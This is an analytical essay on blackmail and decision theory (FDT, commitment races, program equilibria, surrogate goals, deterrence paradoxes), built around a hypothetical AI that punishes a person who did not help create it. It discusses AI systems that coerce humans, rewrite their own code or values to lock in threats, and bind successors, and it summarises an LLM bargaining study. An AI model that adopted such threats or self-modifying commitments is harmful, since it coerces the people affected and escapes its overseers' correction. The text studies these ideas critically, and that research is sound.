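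Anyone trying to prove a result about FDT would also have to solve a more basic problem, which is how to reason from a mathematically false supposition. A victim who follows FDT asks what would happen if his decision procedure led him to pay. If it in fact leads him to refuse, his supposition is mathematically false, much as 7 + 5 = 13 is. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false supposition. By that rule, if FDT recommended paying, the blackmailer would both attack the victim and leave him alone. FDT therefore needs different rules, and Soares and Levinstein admit that nobody has a full theory of them.

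They think the right answers are clear enough in the problems they discuss. That seems fair for Mechanical Blackmail, which specifies how the blackmailer's decision depends on the victim's. But the victim's refusal follows from that specification, and someone facing a real threat would have to find out whether the threatener's policy depended on her own.

According to LessWrong, no one has formally defined a blackmail-free equilibrium or formally shown that timeless or updateless decision theory would give in to blackmail. LessWrong suggests that if either theory did give in, it would probably not be the best theory of rational choice. People who reason this way treat resistance to blackmail partly as a test that a decision theory must pass. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know that FDT is the best theory, and they say that nobody has yet formally defined what "best" would mean.

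## When the agent and the target both choose policies

In Yudkowsky's blackmail model, the countess gives in because she takes the baron's tactic as settled, while he chooses it with her reply in view. If Ann and the agent both choose whole policies, each would like to be in the baron's position. Suppose the agent either punishes people who do not help or never punishes anyone. Ann either helps if the agent would otherwise punish her, or refuses whatever it would do. In the illustration, the table gives the expected value of each combination before the agent exists, with the agent's first and Ann's second:

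| | Ann helps if threatened | Ann refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent punishes people who do not help | 60, −2 | 49.5, −25 |
| The agent never punishes | 50, 0 | 50, 0 |

Two of these combinations are Nash equilibria. In the first, the agent punishes and Ann helps. If Ann switched to refusing, she would lose 25 instead of 2, and if the agent stopped punishing, it would get 50 instead of 60. In the second, the agent never punishes and Ann refuses. The agent would lose 0.5 by starting to punish, and Ann gets 0 with either policy.

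Refusing looks like a mistake if we compare Ann's policies row by row. She does equally well with either policy if the agent never punishes, and better by helping if it does. Game theorists call refusing weakly dominated, because helping is never worse and sometimes better. If the agent's policy would be the same whatever hers was, Ann should be ready to help.

Refusing makes sense only if the agent's policy depends on Ann's. Let *s* be the chance that the agent has a policy of punishing refusal, given that Ann would give in, and *t* the chance given that she would refuse. She loses 2*s* on average by giving in and 25*t* by refusing, so refusing is better when *t* is less than 8% of *s*. If being someone who would refuse only lowered the chance of that policy from 100% to 50%, she would lose 12.5 on average by refusing, compared with 2 by giving in.

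The agent's best policy also depends on who adapts to whom. If Ann adapts to its policy, it should adopt a policy of punishing, which gets it 60. If it has to adapt to hers and she refuses, the best it can get is 50. So we can't tell who will give way just from knowing that both choose policies. If neither does, both get their worst result, but the agent loses only 0.5 compared with leaving her alone, while Ann loses 25.

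### Commitment races

The situation resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver can now only swerve or crash. Kokotajlo argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) that agents who choose purely by expected consequences may race to make commitments like this. He describes such agents as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to believable threats themselves unless they have enough of a reputation to protect.

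An agent that commits quickly has less time to learn what it is committing to. Kokotajlo gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He points out that this could have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to carry out the threat.

Two agents can also commit at the same time. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each rewrite themselves to resist and punish bullies. They use different formulas for a fair division, so a demand that is fair under one formula counts as bullying under the other. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

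The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives a simpler example in a 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but each needs time to check what the other has done. Both may commit before learning that their demands add up to 120%. Each could promise to back down if the demands clashed, but then the other could exploit that promise by demanding more.

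Each agent learns about the others along its own timeline, and Kokotajlo judges who commits first by how much each has learned when it commits, not by clock time. Ann chooses before the agent exists, but if she works out its policy and then picks her best reply, the agent's policy came first in this sense, even if nobody builds the agent for another century. If she decides to refuse without looking at its policy, and the agent later takes her refusal into account, her policy came first.

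The agent can also try to choose its policy first. An agent that follows updateless decision theory already sets aside its knowledge that Ann did not help. It could also set aside what it knows about her policy and punish her based on how people in general might respond. That would be a good bet if it thought the chance of her giving in was above 1/21, the threshold worked out earlier. But if she is someone who refuses, the agent takes a loss by punishing her that it could have avoided by using what it knew about her policy.

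Kokotajlo thinks agents have a strong incentive to become updateless early, since this is like making many commitments at once. Real agents can't work out every consequence of their beliefs in advance, so they have to decide how long to think before they bind themselves. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad he couldn't make the resolution binding.

One objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among humans, so they might be rare among machines too. Kokotajlo replies that a machine can bind itself by changing its code, and that fear for its reputation may restrain it less. Ann can decide never to give in and still lose her nerve, whereas a program could make its policy of punishing much harder to abandon.

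Another suggestion is to commit before modelling the other side. The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* relied on this idea in April 2025, but within days its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". The author now claims only that the method could stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

Avoiding such thoughts resembles Yudkowsky's advice not to think about blackmailers in detail, and can keep the agent's policy from influencing Ann. But if the agent also commits without considering Ann's policy, they can still end up with the outcome where she has refused and it punishes her.

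### Programs that read each other

The agent and the target might seem able to solve this by reading each other's policies. In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers players who submit computer programs that act for them and can read each other. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player can submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests language models in games of this kind, with payoffs of 3 each if both players cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If both submit the copy-checking program, they cooperate and get 3 each. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

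Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, because the copy-checking program would defect even against a program that behaves identically but has one line of code written differently. They study programs that run the opponent's program to see what it does, so that two opponents that act the same get the same treatment.

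These programs can support more than cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for them. As *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* summarises it, any individually rational play can be an equilibrium, even in a game played only once. Play is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as she could guarantee herself whatever the others did.

To apply this to the illustration, we can treat the four combinations in the table as the possible outcomes. The agent can guarantee itself 50 by never punishing, and Ann can limit her loss to 2 by being ready to help. Both do at least this well when Ann gives in, when the agent leaves her alone, and under any random mixture of those two outcomes. The theorem excludes only outcomes in which the clash is too likely. If the agent could demand more burdensome help, Ann could lose almost 25 in an equilibrium, because she would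 lose 25 on average by refusing.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that players can always submit constant programs, which ignore whatever they read. The two original equilibria therefore survive. If Ann's program always helps when threatened and the agent's program always punishes people who do not help, neither side gains by changing its program. The same is true if Ann's program always refuses and the agent's program never punishes.

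Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe a general limitation of folk theorems. The theorems show that players can reach many good outcomes, but the players may have to agree on what would happen without a deal before they can settle on one of those outcomes. In Chicken, if each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who swerves.

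### Giving in some of the time

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races only happen between agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. He would rather make such commitments unprofitable. His way of sharing $10, which keeps someone who demands $6 from averaging more than an even split would bring, also works for larger demands:

| The other player demands | Accept slightly less often than | The other player's average | One's own average |
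|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83.3% | just under $5 | about $3.33 |
| $7 | 71.4% | just under $5 | about $2.14 |
| $9 | 55.6% | just under $5 | about $0.56 |

The other player cannot gain by committing to a demand beforehand, because this does not change the chance of acceptance. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that the occasional refusal is not meant to destroy all of the other player's possible gains, since an unfair offer may be an honest mistake. Two people with slightly different ideas of fairness would lose about one deal in six, which is much better than a war.

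To apply the rule to threats, let *G* be what the threatener gains if the target gives in, and *L* what it loses if she refuses, both compared with not making the threat. Threatening her is not worthwhile if the probability that she gives in is below *L*/(*G* + *L*). In the $10 game, someone who demands $6 instead of $5 gains $1 if the demand is accepted and loses $5 if it is refused, so the threshold is 5/6. In the illustration, the threshold is 1/21, as before, so Ann can give in slightly less often than one time in 21 without making it worthwhile to threaten her.

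The rule helps Ann much less than it helps the player in the $10 game. If that player meets someone who stubbornly demands $6, he still averages about $3.33 instead of nothing. If the agent stubbornly punishes people who do not help, giving in one time in 21 reduces Ann's expected loss only from 25 to about 23.9.

She would also have to know how much the agent would lose by punishing her. Suppose she thought it would lose 10, when it would lose only 1. She would then think it safe to give in up to a third of the time. But if she gave in that often, a policy of punishing her would be worth 53 to the agent, more than the 50 it gets by sparing everyone.

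Kokotajlo has replied that someone who follows Yudkowsky's rule is not a pure consequentialist, as Kokotajlo uses the term. A person facing a demand for $6 gets $4 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so a pure consequentialist always accepts. Kokotajlo agrees that truly rational agents would probably handle commitment races well, but he is less confident that the machines people build will reason this way. Wei Dai doubts that we have a solution even in theory, because he does not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky granted that he had described properties a solution should have without knowing how to derive one from first principles.

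The rule also relies on the other side changing its behaviour when its demands no longer benefit it. An agent might have committed itself to threatening people because it expected most of them to give in. If it doesn't reconsider when it meets Ann, her choice of a probability will not protect her.

### Threats and offers

A policy can seem like a threat or a reward depending on how someone describes it. For example, an agent that punishes everyone who did not help could say that it spares only those who did. It would treat everyone the same way, but the policy would sound like a reward for helping.

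Most modern discussion of this problem starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick holds that one person coerces another out of doing something only if the coercer wants to stop her and tells her of a consequence that would make the act less attractive than not doing it. She must also find this believable and hold back at least partly to avoid the consequence.

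Roko's agent does not fit this definition, because it never tells Ann anything. Even if she helped out of fear, it would not have coerced her in Nozick's sense unless we counted its foreseeable policy as a kind of message. If she refused, it would not have coerced her either way, because Nozick's definition requires the coercer to succeed.

The encyclopedia also explains that threats and offers are hard to tell apart because both can have the form "I will do this if and only if you do that". A robber and a drug company might both propose "your money or your life", but the company could be offering to save someone who is already dying. To tell the proposals apart, we need a baseline situation to compare them with.

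*Coercive Offers* discusses a test that Steiner proposed in 1975. It compares how well the target does by complying, how well she does by not complying, and how things would have gone without the proposal. A proposal that makes both choices worse than the baseline is a threat. If complying is better than the baseline and not complying leaves her where she was, it is an offer. If complying is better and not complying is worse, it is a "throffer". Here is how the test classifies some policies in the illustration, where a reward means something worth 10 to Ann if the agent exists:

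| The agent's policy | What it would do otherwise | Ann helps | Ann does not help | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish only people who do not help | Spare everyone | −2 | −25 | 0 | Threat |
| Spare only people who help | Punish everyone | −2 | −25 | −25 | Offer |
| Reward helpers and punish the rest | Spare everyone | 4 | −25 | 0 | Throffer |
| Reward helpers and spare the rest | Spare everyone | 4 | 0 | 0 | Offer |

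In both of the first two rows, the agent spares only helpers. This is a threat if the agent would otherwise have spared everyone, and an offer if it would otherwise have punished everyone.

*Coercive Offers* objects that Steiner's test is too narrow, because a proposal can be an offer even when the recipient does better by declining it. If the reward in the illustration were worth only 1, Ann would give up 2 by helping and have a 0.6 chance of getting the reward, so she would be 1.4 worse off on average. The agent would still be making her an offer, but a poor one that she could ignore.

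Philosophers also disagree about how to choose the baseline. According to *Coercion* (2026), an ethics course handout, Nozick compares a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than they expected to be, but is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred a "subtraction baseline", which is what would happen without the proposer's intervention.

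The agent's policy can be an offer by one baseline and a threat by the other. If everyone expected the agent to punish the whole population, sparing Ann would look like an offer by Nozick's baseline. By Frankfurt's baseline the same policy is a threat, because nothing would happen to her if the agent did not intervene. Now suppose people expect a benevolent agent to cure everyone's diseases, and it announces that it will cure only those who helped to create it. This looks like a threat compared with what people expected, and like an offer compared with a world in which the agent does not intervene. Roko's agent was supposed to be benevolent, so the second case is fairly close to his.

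### The forum dispute over blackmail

Contributors to LessWrong had a similar argument about the advice not to respond to blackmail. The post *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* starts from the idea that a blackmailer leaves the victim with two options, both worse than some default. It then asks why the default should matter, since it is no longer going to happen once someone is making demands. But without a default, it is hard to distinguish doing good from refraining from harm, and someone could describe not blowing up your car as a charitable gift. The post suggests that "blackmail" may just be our name for the feeling that we shouldn't cooperate, for reasons we can't easily explain.

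Some commenters thought the default depends on what people ought to do. If a passer-by demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond, it seems like blackmail, even though the child would drown if the passer-by did nothing. Others thought the default depends on what both sides would naturally expect, but people can disagree about that. For example, when firefighters go on strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering the public.

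Another commenter proposed distinguishing blackmail from trade by asking what the other side would do if it thought you could not respond to incentives. A demand for money to rescue a child is blackmail if the person is kind and would rescue the child anyway, but a trade if he cares nothing for children and would otherwise walk past. The commenter noted that this test gives people a reason to make themselves cruel, because their threats would then look like offers. One could answer that they would not have made themselves cruel unless they expected other people to respond to it.

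By this test, the agent in the illustration is threatening Ann, since it would spare her if it could not influence her. If it made a habit of punishing everyone just to make sparing helpers look generous, it would still be trying to influence people like her. But if its designers had made it cruel by accident, refusing to help would not deter it, and helping in exchange for mercy might be a sensible trade.

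Another suggestion was to consider what behaviour one's response would encourage. Paying blackmailers encourages them to dig up more secrets, while trading encourages people to stock things one wants. By this test, Ann should treat the agent's policy as blackmail, because she would not want more machines to adopt it. She can apply the test without settling on a default, but she still needs some reason to think that the agent's policy responds to hers.

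### Bargaining from a fair starting point

Formal theories of bargaining need a baseline too. John Nash's bargaining solution, for example, selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without an agreement. Suppose Ann and the agent could agree that she will help with probability *x*. The agent would get 50 + 10*x* and Ann would get −2*x*.

If the agent would leave Ann alone when they failed to agree, she would gain nothing by helping, so *x* would be 0. But if it would punish her, the agent would get 49.5 and Ann −25 without an agreement. Nash's solution then maximises (0.5 + 10*x*)(25 − 2*x*). That product increases up to *x* = 1, so under this threat the supposedly fair agreement has Ann helping for certain.

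To resist threats, a bargaining solution would have to measure gains against a baseline outcome that neither side had worsened to get a better deal. In the illustration, that baseline is clearly 50 for the agent and 0 for Ann. In less clear cases, the parties might disagree about the baseline as much as about how to divide the gains.

Another approach is to make hasty commitments easier to revise. Open-minded updatelessness, proposed in 2023, is meant for agents that commit before they have thought of every relevant possibility. When such an agent learns of a new possibility, it asks which policy it would have chosen at the start if it had known about it.

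Suppose the agent adopted its policy of punishing people without considering that some might refuse to help on principle. Once the idea occurred to it, it could look at the choice again as if from the beginning, and might decide to spare people like Ann. Just learning that Ann had not helped would not make it reconsider, because it had already allowed for that possibility. But others may exploit an agent that is willing to revise its commitments, so it may be tempted to ignore new ideas that would weaken its position.

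### Safe Pareto improvements

People can also try to make conflict less harmful without settling who should give way. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. Roughly, a safe Pareto improvement changes how people bargain so that the result is a Pareto improvement however they would otherwise have bargained.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how this could work in a version of Chicken. The drivers write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper, having bound themselves to act in a certain way for each combination. The new payoffs are better for at least one of them in every case:

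| What the drivers choose | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| The first dares, the second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| The first swerves, the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both drivers write "dare", a random draw decides whether they crash or both swerve. The chance of a crash is 5/12, so each driver gets −2 on average. If only the first driver writes "dare", the second takes an even more submissive option, which she would never choose on her own. That option gives him 8 and her 0, and he then transfers 3 to her.

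Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers face the same strategic problem as before and should write down whatever they would have done on the road. Each can therefore accept the arrangement while still expecting the other to swerve.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of agreement on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Allowing the players to pay each other made improvements through such agreements much more common and more valuable. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because they give the players more to divide.

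Ann and the agent cannot make an arrangement like this one, because both sides have to bind themselves before the game begins. A *surrogate goal* needs less cooperation. It is an extra goal that someone gives their AI representative to divert threats towards something harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants Bob to leave a market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob tells his AI system to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the system refuses and she burns it, Bob's business is unharmed.

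In the illustration, Ann could let a machine assistant decide whether she helps. The assistant would have to object to the agent wasting 1 of its own resources as strongly as Ann objects to losing 50. If the agent then threatened to waste 1, and did so after the assistant refused, the agent would still end up with 49.5, but Ann would end up with 0 instead of −25. She would still lose 2 whenever the assistant gave in.

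She probably could not do this in her own head. She would know that the waste would not hurt her, so she would refuse, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues had a similar worry about language models, so one of their methods uses three separate conversations. In the first, the model detects a surrogate threat. In the second, it translates the surrogate into the ordinary threat it replaces. In the third, it responds to the ordinary threat without seeing the surrogate.

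They tested this and other methods on 101 scenarios, using models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples, was best at making models respond to surrogate threats as they do to ordinary ones. The three-step method was a close second and had the fewest side effects. Simply instructing the model worked much worse. These results show the behaviour is feasible in simple cases where the system can only give in or refuse. The experiments did not test whether a real opponent would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

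Even if Alice believes that Bob's system has a surrogate goal, she has no reason to prefer burning money to attacking Bob, since the system responds the same way to both. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the system slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats. But if an opponent overlooked the surrogate goal, this change could make the system handle real threats in ways Bob did not want.

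The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that if conflict becomes less harmful, each side may make higher demands, much as people with insurance may take more risks. The other side might refuse to take part for that reason. It adds that surrogate goals may work only if a system adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. In its view, developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval and making no exception for a war in which no human is left to ask.

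The Center also describes a result from 2024 that could limit the damage more directly. Under certain assumptions, agents would each accept an arrangement that leaves none of them worse off than if they had given in completely. In the illustration, Ann would then lose at most 2 in a clash, instead of 25. But the agents in that result can make their commitments depend on each other's, which Ann cannot do with a machine that nobody has built.

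## Should one keep to a policy after it has failed?

Ann and the agent can each choose a sensible policy and still end up in the outcome that is worst for both, where she refuses to help and it punishes her. Her refusal was supposed to make threats pointless and its threat was supposed to make her help, but neither policy worked. Each might now do better by dropping their policy, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a good enough reason to drop it.

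The agent reaches this point at step 4, when it knows that Ann did not help and can get 99 by punishing her or 100 by sparing her. Ann usually doesn't reach it, because she has already made her choice by the time anyone punishes her. She would be in a similar position if, before choosing, she saw the agent's finished program and learned that it would punish her for not helping, whatever her policy was. In the illustration, she would then lose 2 by helping and 25 on average by refusing.

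### Threatening nuclear retaliation

During the Cold War, philosophers asked whether a country should carry out a nuclear threat that had failed to prevent an attack. Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a superpower that can prevent such an attack only by threatening to retaliate. It expects spies to find out if it is bluffing, so it has to intend to retaliate. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent civilians, and the extra fallout might destroy the human race.

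Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. It has four features:

- To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, the defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it happens.
- That intention would very likely prevent the offence.
- Both harms are very large, and the threatened harm is roughly as great as the offence or smaller.
- If the offence happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

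Most people think it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. A man who plans a murder is no better if his victim happens to die of a heart attack before he can act. Kavka argues that special deterrent situations are an exception, because forming the intention to retaliate will probably prevent a catastrophe, with only a small risk that the defender will ever act on it. It can therefore be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

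He explains this by saying that some intentions have autonomous effects, which occur whether or not anyone acts on the intention. The intention to retaliate influences the other side, and if it deters them, the occasion to retaliate never arises.

Kavka also argues that a rational and morally good person could not form such an intention. To intend something rationally, one must be disposed to do it because of one's reasons for doing it, and this person knows he will have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. He could vow to retaliate, but he would only be trying to intend it. Kavka calls him "a captive in the prison of his own virtue", because he could form the intention only by becoming less good or less rational.

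The agent is in a weaker position than Kavka's superpower, which forms its intention before the attack and can influence the enemy by doing so. The agent cannot intend anything until Ann has chosen, so its intention has no autonomous effects on her. Keeping 2 for herself is also hardly an extremely harmful and unjust offence, though Roko's agent might disagree if people died because it started late. Even where Kavka approves of forming the intention, he thinks carrying it out would be wrong.

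### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, finds the same difficulty in a case without war or threats. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check her intention, and if she passes, the money will be in her account by 10 a.m. After that, she is free to change her mind and not drink.

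If she plans to change her mind tomorrow, she does not intend to drink the toxin, and the scanner will detect this. The contract also rules out ways of forcing herself, such as hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink, or a hypnotist to implant the intention. At midnight she knows that by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and that drinking will only make her ill. Kavka concludes that she cannot form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. The money gives her a reason to *intend* to drink, but she has no reason to *drink*, and he thinks our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe.

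An agent deciding whether to punish Ann is like someone in Kavka's toxin puzzle who was never scanned for an intention to drink and so won no money. If she drank the toxin now, it would be only because intending to drink it might have won her the money. Kavka argues that people cannot intend to do something they know they will have no reason to do. If he is right, existing earlier would not have been enough for the agent to form an intention to punish Ann. It would also have needed a reason to punish her when the time came, such as a desire for revenge, or a program that left it no choice.

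### Gauthier's case for carrying out threats

David Gauthier, whose work on choosing whole policies partly anticipated functional decision theory (FDT), rejected this separation between intending and acting. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) he argued that if it is rational to adopt a threat, it is also rational to carry it out. A country should consider the chance that a threat will fail before adopting it. If the threat still has the best expected result, the country knowingly accepts that risk, and the failure gives it no new reason to back down. A country that would never carry out the threat could not have made it sincerely.

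Like Gauthier, Dworkin holds in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) that a justified threat needs no separate justification when the time comes to carry it out, though he asks whether the threat is permissible and Gauthier asks whether it is rational. He contrasts this view with that of Kavka and David Lewis, who treat making a threat and carrying it out as logically independent questions.

In *Devil's Bargains*, Lewis sides with Kavka against Gauthier, though he thinks most of Gauthier's paper is right. He praises it for distinguishing paradoxical cases of deterrence from others. There is no paradox, for example, when a country would benefit from retaliating, because it can easily mean its threat. Lewis also notes that the stakes can be so high that pursuing one's aims irrationally would be morally wrong. The moral and practical versions of the paradox then become the same.

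In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit illustrates the difference between a rational disposition and a rational act. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational, then asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. The robber can no longer gain anything by threatening him. Taking the drug was rational, but that does not make what the man says under its influence rational.

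The man in Parfit's story is a target, like Ann, so the same distinction applies to refusing. It could be rational for Ann to become someone who always refuses but irrational for her to refuse in a particular case.

According to MacIntosh (2013), Gauthier meant his 1984 theory to count both promises to cooperate and threats to retaliate as rational, but by 1994 he defended only the promises. Roughly, his later test asks whether carrying out a plan leaves one better off than never having adopted it. Paying a driver the $1,000 she was promised for a rescue from the desert passes, because without the promise the traveller would have died there. Retaliating after a threat has failed to prevent an attack does not pass, because the country has already suffered the attack and retaliating harms it further. In the illustration, the agent would have 100 if it had never adopted a policy of punishing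 and gets 99 by carrying it out, so under the later test it should spare Ann.

MacIntosh doubts that either of Gauthier's theories makes such acts rational. He argues that people can rationally intend such acts only if they may also change what they want. For example, a prisoner who promises to cooperate would have to come to care more about keeping promises than about getting a short sentence. This would not help an agent that had never made Ann a promise or a threat, because changing what it wants can no longer influence her.

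### Paying one dollar to avoid ruin

Schwarz objects to FDT with a case in which a policy of refusing to pay has failed to prevent blackmail. A blackmailer knows something that would ruin you, and you can escape by paying $1 once. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is beside the point, since you are already being blackmailed. He adds that you will certainly never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not protect you from anyone else.

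A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, no one who would refuse ever receives the demand, so the case is impossible. Schwarz answered that his blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only when the blackmailer mistakes fewer than one refuser in a million for someone who would pay. At higher error rates, refusing costs more than $1 on average, and FDT agrees with Schwarz that you should pay.

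Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. He says you would be insane not to pay, while Yudkowsky and Soares say you would be irrational to pay.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) starts from the principle that when you know for certain what each option would bring, you should take the one that is best for you. His example is a problem called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will go off and burn you slowly to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion.

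You can see the bomb, so under MacAskill's principle you should take the right box, pay $100 and live. Under FDT you should take the left box and burn. People who would take the right box on seeing a bomb almost always find one and pay $100, while people who would take the left box almost always find it empty and pay nothing. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse for you than losing $100 a trillion trillion times over. The calculation is the same as for a blackmailer who makes mistakes, with a smaller chance of error and a worse result.

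Someone who commented on MacAskill's draft compared the objection to a gambler's complaint after losing a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in the gambler's favor. The bet was still a good one even though it lost. But a gambler who has lost usually has nothing left to decide, whereas the person looking at the bomb can still take the other box.

Another reply is that if you saw a bomb, you would have much better reason to think that someone had misinformed you about the predictor than that it had made a one in a trillion trillion mistake. Taking the right-hand box could then be sensible under FDT too. This explains why most of us would pay the $100, but it does not answer MacAskill, because his example assumes that you know how reliable the predictor is.

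Defenders of FDT have a better case when they point to what people would do beforehand. Someone stranded in Parfit's desert would willingly wear a device that would blow off her arm if she later refused to pay the driver. If such a device would be worth paying for, learning to keep one's word without it seems even better. Critics of FDT can agree that this is a useful skill. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to call paying the driver rational, or irrational but the result of a good habit. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating theories like FDT as theories of commitment.

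In Ann's case, though, the disagreement affects what the agent has reason to do. A person in the desert can commit to paying before the driver decides, and she will then pay, whatever we call it. The agent had no chance to commit before Ann chose, so it has a reason to punish her only if it should keep good commitments that it *would* have wanted to make, as well as those it has made.

### When one's own existence depends on the policy

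An agent that punishes Ann to make its own existence more likely already knows that it exists. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 essay on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, gives a similar example. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you and guesses whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your leg for no benefit. His guesses are 99.9% accurate, and he wakes you only if he predicts that you would do it. You have now been awake for thirty years.

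The essay says that under functional decision theory, you should cut off your leg, because people who would do so are much more likely to wake up. Its author thinks this is crazy, since you are already awake and cutting off your leg cannot make that more certain. One commenter replied that the author's reasoning also justifies taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. That is true, but a causal decision theorist would take both boxes anyway, so the comparison will persuade only people who already prefer taking one box.

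Schwarz gives a similar case, in which a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have a child, and he leads a worse life than someone who follows causal decision theory (CDT). A commenter objected that the father and grandfather would have needed the same reason, and so on back through the generations, so the chain could never have begun. But the case only requires it to be fairly likely that this man's father reasoned as he does.

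In both cases, as in the agent's, someone accepts a loss to make likely an event that has already happened. The agent loses much less than a leg, and most of the harm falls on Ann. That may make it easier for the agent to punish her, but it doesn't give the agent a better reason to do so.

These cases also raise the question of how much knowledge an agent should set aside when judging a policy. To find a reason to punish Ann in the illustration, the agent has to set aside its knowledge that it exists and of what she did. It could also set aside its knowledge that its creators were human, or that they responded to threats at all. It would then have to consider every kind of creature that might have built it, including some that would refuse to build anything that made threats.

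Ann has no obvious starting point either. Before she heard of the agent, she had no policy towards it. If she imagines a version of herself who knew about threats in general but not about this one, she has to decide what else that person knew. A blackmail problem avoids this difficulty by specifying the blackmailer's error rate and goals. In ordinary life, people who ask what they would have committed to may get different answers depending on how far back they go.

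### What counts as doing better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by its results. They accept that no theory does best everywhere, since someone could always reward or punish people for following a particular one. They therefore compare theories only on "fair" problems, in which people have accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on how they behave in that problem. They say they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival.

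On this view Newcomb's problem is fair, but a problem in which a mind reader pays people for following evidential decision theory (EDT) is not. Roko's scenario is probably fair to Ann too, because the agent punishes people for not helping, whatever theory led them to that choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a technical difficulty with this definition. Suppose someone punishes everybody who acts as a copy of a particular FDT follower would. That follower always loses, although the punishment depends only on behaviour. It would be fairer to compare her result with that of a CDT follower who has to act differently from a copy of herself. But Yudkowsky and Soares know of no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem that is unfair to another.

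Schwarz thinks the idea of fairness already favours FDT. He says a causal decision theorist will call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome also depends on the closed box's contents, which the player cannot control. An evidential decision theorist will say that the relevant dependence is evidential, and that by this standard EDT often does better than FDT. The 2026 essay likewise argues that each theory does best by its own measure.

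The measures disagree even about a simple blackmail problem. Take the mechanical blackmailer again, with an error rate of 0.09%:

| Whose losses to average | People who pay | People who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who get the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Everyone she considers blackmailing | $1,000 | $900 |

Schwarz prefers something closer to the first row. He would test a theory by its results across a wide range of problems, however people came to face them, and he thinks selfish people who follow CDT generally do better on that test. He accepts that in a world like ours, purely selfish people might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT, but he does not think this makes FDT's advice correct.

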